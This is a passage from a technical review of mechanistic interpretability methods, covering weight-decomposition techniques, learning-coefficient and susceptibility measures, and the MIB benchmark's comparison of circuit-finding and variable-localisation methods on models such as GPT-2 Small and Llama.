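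In the four-layer model, VPD's subcomponents had done about as well as transcoders on a similar test when Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1. Cao and colleagues blame VPD's training signal, which comes largely from the model's final output and has to pass back through many layers in a deep model. They also argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions, so activations should also be used to choose between them.

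Their alternative, ASPD, ties each subcomponent to one feature of the residual stream and turns it on only when that feature is active. Training requires the features to reconstruct the stream and the active subcomponents to reconstruct the matrix's output. In Gemma-2-2B, the judge's success rate rose to 62% and the overlap fell to 3%. Adding the goal of reconstructing the matrix's output to VPD helped, but not enough to match ASPD. When Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to the sentences about Mary and John, it also found subcomponents in several of the known heads that correspond to those heads' functions, such as detecting a repeated name.

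ASPD's developers ran the comparison on only one matrix per model, so better settings for VPD might narrow the gap. More importantly, ASPD gives up part of what made decomposition informative about interactions. Cao and colleagues tested VPD's requirements that the parts sum to the original weights and withstand independent ablations, found mixed or negative effects, and left them out. ASPD's training therefore doesn't ensure that a researcher can safely remove any combination of inactive subcomponents. The six subcomponents for "her" were also easy to interpret.

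### How far the weights can move together

A different approach measures how far the weights can move together before the loss rises. Near the trained weights, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the trained loss shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε decreases. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

If one weight changes by u and the loss rises by u², the weight can move by up to √ε in either direction, so λ is 1/2. With two weights and a loss of u² + v², the allowed settings form a disc with area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of (u + v)², which is the loss of the earlier two-weight unit apart from a factor of two. Changing either weight alone raises the loss, but raising one and lowering the other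 by the same amount doesn't. The allowed settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is only 1/2.

Each independent direction that the data constrain in this way adds 1/2 to λ. A direction along which the loss rises only as u⁴ adds 1/4, and an unused direction adds nothing. Rescaling the layers can make a ranking of single weights arbitrary, but it multiplies the volume by at most a constant, so λ does not change.

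Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers instead use Langevin sampling, which takes many small steps through the space of weights. Each step moves the weights slightly towards lower loss on a batch of data, pulls them back towards their trained values w*, and adds random noise to all of them. In the long run, the sampler should visit a setting w with a probability proportional to

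exp(−τL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here L is the loss, τ controls how strongly the sampler favours low loss, and γ controls the pull towards the trained weights. The estimate of λ is τ times the average rise in loss across the weight settings the sampler visits.

A single direction, along which moving the weights by u raises the loss by ½μu², shows why this works. If the pull is weak, the noise spreads u around zero with a variance of 1/(τμ), so the average rise in loss is 1/(2τ). Multiplying by τ gives 1/2 for any curvature μ, because the weights move less along steeper directions, which exactly offsets the steepness.

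### Susceptibilities in small models

The coefficient is a single number for a set of weights and doesn't show what those weights do. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, get more detail from the same kind of sampling by relating a component's noise to the loss on particular tokens. They define the susceptibility of a component to a token as

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the rise in overall loss when only that component's weights move, ℓ is the loss on the token in its context, and L is the average loss over all text. Up to a constant factor, the same number tells how fast the average of φ would change if the data contained slightly more of that token in that context.

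Suppose two random draws raise the overall loss by 0.1 and 0.3, and the token's relative loss (its loss minus the average) is 0 in the first draw and 0.2 in the second. The covariance is 0.01, so χ is −0.01. Noise that damages the component raises this token's loss more than most, which suggests that the component helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". If the relative loss were 0.2 in the first draw and 0 in the second, χ would be +0.01, which they call "suppression". That word may be too strong. Because the formula subtracts the average loss, a component that helps with a token, but less than it helps with most others, also gets a positive value.

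Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the 16 heads of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and no MLPs, using 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text. The main patterns of variation across tokens and heads separated the heads that continue repeated sequences from those that handle common short phrases, in agreement with earlier studies of the same kind of model.

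That agreement is encouraging, since the analysis used no information about what each head did. But one pattern explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the heads within a layer responded to tokens in nearly the same way, and the differences between them must lie in the small amount of variance that remains. Baker and colleagues also found that a token's susceptibility was almost unrelated to the change in its loss after ablating the head. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities carry new information, but it also means that ablation can't be used to check them.

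In a follow-up, *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) found finer structure. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, after removing the variation common to all heads. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar values across the heads. The researchers found 510 clusters, including one for the exponent 2 in expressions such as "a ** 2" and another for the words "True" and "False". Half of the clusters matched features that others had extracted from the activations of Pythia-70M, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

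### A test against ablation in Pythia-1B

These studies didn't compare the geometry of the loss with a mechanism established separately in a large model. Ji and colleagues attempted this in Pythia-1B. They chose the task of closing nested brackets in the right order because the correct algorithm is known exactly. Pythia-1B is only moderately good at it, with 59.5% accuracy on closing brackets of four types. In most of its errors, it opens another bracket, which is also legal at that point. They first identified a five-stage circuit by intervening on activations, then measured the loss around each of the model's 144 heads and MLPs at all 154 saved training checkpoints.

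Ji and colleagues raise a serious objection to the usual way of sampling. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained model. With a pull toward the trained weights strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate depended on the pull and hardly at all on the loss. They instead moved all the weights of one component together, one component at a time, and kept only weight values within a region where the predictions were preserved.

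Between neighbouring stages of training, changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its effect under ablation (median rank correlation 0.51). Most of this correlation came from a trend that all the components shared, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. The number of constrained directions was more specific to each component. It followed changes in causal effect across the whole model, but not the continued growth of components already in the circuit.

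The results for pairs of components are more relevant to interactions. Ji and colleagues compare the rise in loss from changing all the weights of two components together with the sum of the rises from changing each component alone. If u and v now stand for the changes to the two components, and the loss is ½(u + v)², the difference is uv, the Hessian cross-term that single changes can't reveal. In Pythia-1B, these mixed terms tracked the interactions measured by ablating pairs of components. One would expect this link between weights and activations, because a change to a component's weights can affect the rest of the network only through that component's output. Patching the changed output into the original model therefore gives exactly the same predictions.

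### What the methods reveal about a single weight

A decomposition divides each weight among the subcomponents. In the four-weight matrix from earlier, the weight of 2 in the top left is 1.5 + 0.5, and the weight of 1 beside it is 1.5 − 0.5. On the input (1, 1), the layer needs only the 1.5 in each. The decomposition therefore shows how much of a weight's value the model needs on a particular input, but it doesn't directly show what deleting the weight would do, because deletion removes part of both subcomponents. A super weight could in principle form its own subcomponent, since a matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank one.

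The learning coefficient, λ, can be calculated for one weight, but it is more informative for a group. With a loss of (u + v)², λ is 1/2 for each weight alone and also 1/2 for the pair. Two independent weights would have a λ of 1 together, so the lower value shows that these two can compensate for each other. However, λ doesn't measure how much a weight matters. If the loss rises with the square of the change in a weight, λ is 1/2 whether moving that weight multiplies the loss many times over or has a barely measurable effect.

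Susceptibilities would show which tokens are most sensitive to small changes in a weight. Like the learning coefficient, they describe the loss near the trained value. Setting a weight to zero can be a much larger change than any the sampler makes, and the loss may behave differently that far from the trained value.

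## Comparing the methods on a shared benchmark

When two methods find different circuits for the same task, researchers have no known correct circuit to check them against, because nobody designed the mechanism inside a trained model. Published scores are also hard to compare, since researchers often test a new method on their own choice of model, prompts and measure. They can compare methods more fairly by testing them on a network built or trained to use a known algorithm, or by agreeing on behavioural tests for ordinary models.

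### Networks with a known algorithm

Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind released in 2023, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer. Each step of the program becomes specific attention heads or MLPs, so a researcher knows which components a circuit search should find. But compiled weights differ from trained ones, and a method that works on them may fail on an ordinary model.

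InterpBench (2024) is a set of small transformers, each trained so that swapping an activation between two inputs has the same effect as swapping the matching variable in a chosen algorithm. The algorithms are simple because someone has to write them by hand.

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combines both approaches. Most of the benchmark uses ordinary models, but one network is in the style of InterpBench, trained on a simplified version of the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. Because this network's true connections are known, a method's score on it is the chance that it ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

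### The tasks and models

The four ordinary models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Besides the sentences about Mary and John, the tasks are adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about a colour stated in the prompt, and answering school science questions from the easy and challenging sets of ARC. It makes little sense to explain how a model does a task it can't do, so the benchmark leaves out some combinations of model and task. GPT-2 Small, for instance, answers only 6% of the colour questions correctly and appears only in the task about Mary and John. For circuits, 11 combinations remain.

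Every prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions. In the sentences about Mary and John, the version used to test circuits replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Bob". Researchers develop their methods on public data and then submit them for scoring on a private test set. For this task, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

### Scoring circuits of every size

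Each method scores the model's connections, and the benchmark tests circuits made of the top 0.1%, the top 0.2%, and so on through ten sizes up to the whole model. It replaces activations outside each circuit with those from the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit's logit difference matches that of the model with every component ablated, and 1 if it matches that of the full model.

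Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against circuit size and calculate two scores from the curve. The area under the curve is larger if the circuits favour the right answer more strongly. The area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, here called the distance, is smaller if the circuits match the full model more closely.

Suppose two methods each supply circuits with 20%, 50% and 100% of the connections:

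| Method | Faithfulness at 20% | At 50% | At 100% | Area under curve | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.685 | 0.115 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.915 | 0.115 |

Between 20% and 50%, method A has an average faithfulness of 0.7 over a width of 0.3, which gives an area of 0.21. Between 50% and 100%, the average is 0.95 over a width of 0.5, which adds 0.475. Method A's distance from the full model is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 over the first range and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 over the second. Method B has the same distance because it overshoots the full model by as much as A falls short. A circuit can overshoot if it leaves out components that lower the score of the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

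Scoring circuits of many sizes avoids the need to choose a cutoff, but large circuits dominate the result. Half of the range lies between 50% and 100% of the connections, and only a hundredth lies below 1%. A method that finds a perfect circuit with 0.5% of the connections therefore scores only about 0.01 better than one that needs 2%. A useless method, whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model, gets an area of 0.25 and a distance of 0.75 rather than 0 and 1, because the curve still rises from 0 to 1 over the last half of the range. When Mueller and colleagues gave every connection a random score, the distances were between 0.68 and 0.75.

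### Which circuit methods did best

The table shows the distance for the three combinations tested with every method (lower is better). The last column shows the score on the network with the known circuit (higher is better).

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | Mary and John, Qwen | Colour questions, Qwen | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
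| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, moving activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching on neurons | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients on neurons | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.62 |

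The learned mask comes from an optimisation that ablates many connections at once to find which ones the model can do without. The information flow routes method keeps a connection if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input, without intervening on the model.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution methods and mask optimisation work best, and that integrated gradients that move the input perform best overall. That method's average distance across all 11 combinations was 0.07, compared with 0.72 for random scores. Mask optimisation needed too much memory for the larger models.

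#### Exact single effects against estimates

Exact patching measures the effects that attribution patching only estimates, so its poor results in Qwen are surprising. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. The method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of ablating one connection may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

The results fit the first explanation better. Attribution patching estimates the same single effects, so it should have the same weakness, but its distances in Qwen were 0.15 and 0.07, compared with 0.49 and 0.36 for exact patching. It should also miss strictly redundant connections, because it uses the slope in the intact run, but its average distance over the 11 combinations was 0.08, nearly as good as the 0.07 for moving the whole input. Missing redundant connections therefore seems to do little harm on this measure and these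 tasks.

The methods rank differently on the known circuit. Information flow routes, which barely beat random scores in Qwen, tie with the overall winner here at 0.71, while exact patching does worse than guessing. This comparison is rough because it uses a single small network. The random scores, averaged over three draws, came out at 0.44 instead of 0.5, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.81 may be due to chance.

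#### Neurons or connections

Scoring connections worked much better than scoring neurons. With integrated gradients, the average distance was 0.07 for connections and 0.32 for neurons.

Part of this gap follows from how the benchmark's developers measure size. They count a whole component as all of its outgoing connections, and a neuron as the corresponding fraction of them. If a head has 100 outgoing connections and the task needs three, a method that selects connections adds three to the measured size, while one that selects the whole head adds 100. The result therefore shows that selecting connections gives smaller circuits, but not that neuron scores are less accurate. Measured by the area under the curve, which rewards strong performance, neurons even beat connections on the colour questions in Gemma and Llama.

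#### The replacement values

For attribution patching, taking replacement values from the corrupted prompts gave an average distance of 0.08, while using average activations gave 0.19. On the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 Small, the distances were 0.03 with corrupted-prompt values and 0.29 with average activations. The optimal constants that Li and Janson proposed gave 0.30, no better than the averages.

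Mueller and colleagues expected this, because they also use corrupted prompts to test the circuits. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of searching with the same ablation as the test, but doesn't establish which ablation is best. On the known circuit the order reverses, with 0.78 for averages, 0.77 for optimal constants and 0.73 for corrupted prompts. Li and Janson prefer to learn the constants and the circuit together, but that would have taken too much compute here.

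### Finding variables inside an activation

The benchmark's other track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. If this is correct, swapping in the position from a prompt where the third option is right should make the model give the letter of the third option in the current prompt. A method's score is its interchange accuracy on prompts that the model normally gets right.

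Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of dividing an activation into parts, including ordinary hidden dimensions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that represents each activation with a few active features out of many, then reconstructs the activation from them. Its developers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept. For all three methods, the researchers trained a mask to select which parts to swap. DAS instead learns the directions themselves from the hypothesis.

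The table shows percent accuracy in Llama, averaged over layers. The city task tests whether a method can change the country a model associates with a city without changing the associated continent or language.

| What was swapped | Answer position, colour questions | Answer position, easy science | Country of a city | Carried digit in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 77 | 74 | 58 | 54 |
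| Hidden dimensions | 66 | 69 | 53 | 47 |
| Principal components | 53 | 72 | 48 | 37 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 58 | 55 | 50 | 38 |
| The whole activation | 46 | 47 | 47 | 35 |

DAS did best, as expected, since it is the only method that builds its directions for the variable being tested. Surprisingly, sparse autoencoder features did no better than hidden dimensions and usually did worse. This counts against using these features to locate a variable chosen in advance. They may still help discover concepts nobody thought to look for, which the benchmark doesn't test.

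Li and Subramani got a similar result with circuits built from sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. They compared how much a task's accuracy fell when they removed its own features or neurons with how much it fell when they removed another task's. The difference was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. The features recurred across examples only slightly more often than the neurons did.

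Reporting a method's score in its best layer instead of its average across layers can make the method look better than it is. On the colour questions, swapping the whole activation correctly changes the answer letter 100% of the time in the best layer of Gemma and Llama, and 99% in that of Qwen. Such scores are expected at the last token of the last layer, because the model computes its answer from that activation.

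### The 2025 shared task

Arad and colleagues ran a competition on the benchmark at the BlackboxNLP workshop. Three teams entered eight circuit methods, and one team entered two methods for variables.

One team averaged the scores of four circuit methods, three of them attribution methods. On the sentences about Mary and John, this raised the area under the curve to 2.43 in GPT-2 Small and 1.88 in Qwen. The competition paper compares these results with 1.85 and 1.63 for integrated gradients, but those baselines match the ones that Mueller and colleagues report for the public test set. The competition used the private test set, for which they report 1.89 and 1.73. The averaged scores still beat these baselines, although exact patching had already reached 2.39 in GPT-2 Small.

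Another team repeatedly resampled the training prompts and dropped connections whose scores changed sign. They also kept a fixed share of connections with positive scores and chose the rest by absolute size. On the private test set, the method's areas of 1.89 in GPT-2 Small and 1.71 in Qwen were no improvement, but its area in Llama was 2.39, compared with 2.04 for integrated gradients. Its distances were among the best on most tasks, but on the colour questions in Llama its distance was 0.45, about three times that of integrated gradients.

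For variables, the winning methods added non-linear steps to the training of DAS. In Llama, accuracy rose from 58% to 70% for a city's country, from 75% to 84% for its continent and from 63% to 72% for its language. A variant with one simple non-linear function did about as well as one with an added MLP. Some of the gain could come from better settings, since Mueller and colleagues hadn't tuned their baselines exhaustively. Arad and colleagues want further checks that the new features are variables the model uses, given the dispute over non-linear maps.

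No team or baseline found convincing evidence of a carried digit in the models. In Llama, the simpler non-linear method scored 53% and DAS scored 54%. The models may add numbers without computing the carried digit separately.

### What the scores reward

The carried digit also shows how much a result depends on the corrupted prompts. When Mueller and colleagues first swapped between sums that differ only in whether there is a carry, DAS seemed to find the variable in the middle layers of Llama. But it had probably found the tens digit of the answer, which always changes with the carry in these pairs. The swaps failed with randomly chosen sums, where the carry and the tens digit don't always change together. The benchmark therefore uses both kinds of pair.

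For circuits, the area under the curve rewards strong performance on the task, while the distance is better suited to judging whether a circuit fully accounts for the model. On the sentences about Mary and John in Gemma, the best method's area was 3.20, which means its circuits preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did. Those circuits can't be a complete account of a model that does the task less well. Mueller and colleagues build separate circuits for the two measures, taking the connections with the highest scores for the area and those with the largest absolute scores for the distance.

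Neither score detects missing backups, so a circuit with only one unit of the redundant pair would get a perfect distance of 0. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic test of completeness for ordinary models. Comparison with the known circuit partly makes up for this, because a method loses points if it ranks a true connection low.

The choice of models and tasks also limits the benchmark. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks call for a single-token answer. Five of the methods in the table have distances of 0.02 or 0.03 in GPT-2 Small, so the field's favourite example can no longer separate them. Results from GPT-2 Small can also mislead, since exact patching was excellent there but poor in Qwen. Similarly, a competition entry that traced whole paths through the network had a distance of 0.02 in GPT-2 Small and 0.57 in Qwen. The best distance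 on the challenging science questions was 0.18, which leaves more room for improvement.

### Variation between runs

The benchmark's main tables give one number per method, without an estimate of error. Comparing results on its two test sets gives a rough idea of how much the numbers vary. For Llama on the easy science questions, attribution patching had a distance of 0.11 on the public set and 0.20 on the private one, although each set has 1,188 questions. Differences of a few hundredths are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

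In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied this variation in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three tasks: the sentences about Mary and John, subject–verb agreement, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect with exact patching, and often larger than the mean with attribution patching.

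This error matters less for a circuit based on many prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the error to a tenth of the mean. But even a small error can move a connection across the cutoff, so the list of selected connections can change more than the scores do.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times and repeated the search. The average overlap between two circuits was 0.56, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72 of their 128 distinct connections. New datasets from the same source gave an overlap of 0.79, and rephrased prompts gave 0.80. Oddly, resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, so the lower figure may not reflect sampling error alone.

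Changing the settings had even larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of integrated gradients found circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the task about years, and the circuits shared only three connections. On the sentences about Mary and John, one pair of circuits shared only one. However, all seven circuits in that comparison gave a different answer from the full model at least 69% of the time, so the differences between them are weak evidence about whether circuits that work would also differ.

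Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. This threshold would help readers judge a list of connections, but it could be too strict for a claim about a mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits for both a copying task and subject–verb agreement. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select.

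### Random controls

A faithfulness score needs a comparison with random circuits of the same size, because large circuits can recover some performance by chance and the area score gives credit for the whole model. The benchmark uses three random draws, which are enough to show that a distance of 0.03 is impressive and one of 0.69 is not, but too few to show whether a small advantage over chance is real.

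In ablation tests, another task's circuit is a stricter control than a random set of components. Li and Subramani also took pairs of task circuits and removed the heads and MLPs that were in one circuit but not the other. For addition, this eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, it did about as much damage to other tasks as to the task itself, or more.

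When a method searches for a variable, the most useful control is to run the same search in a copy of the model with random weights. The benchmark's baselines don't include this control. It matters most for the non-linear methods, because Sutter and colleagues used more flexible functions to reach 100% interchange accuracy in untrained language models. The rise from 58% to 70% for a city's country would be much more convincing if the same training failed on random weights.
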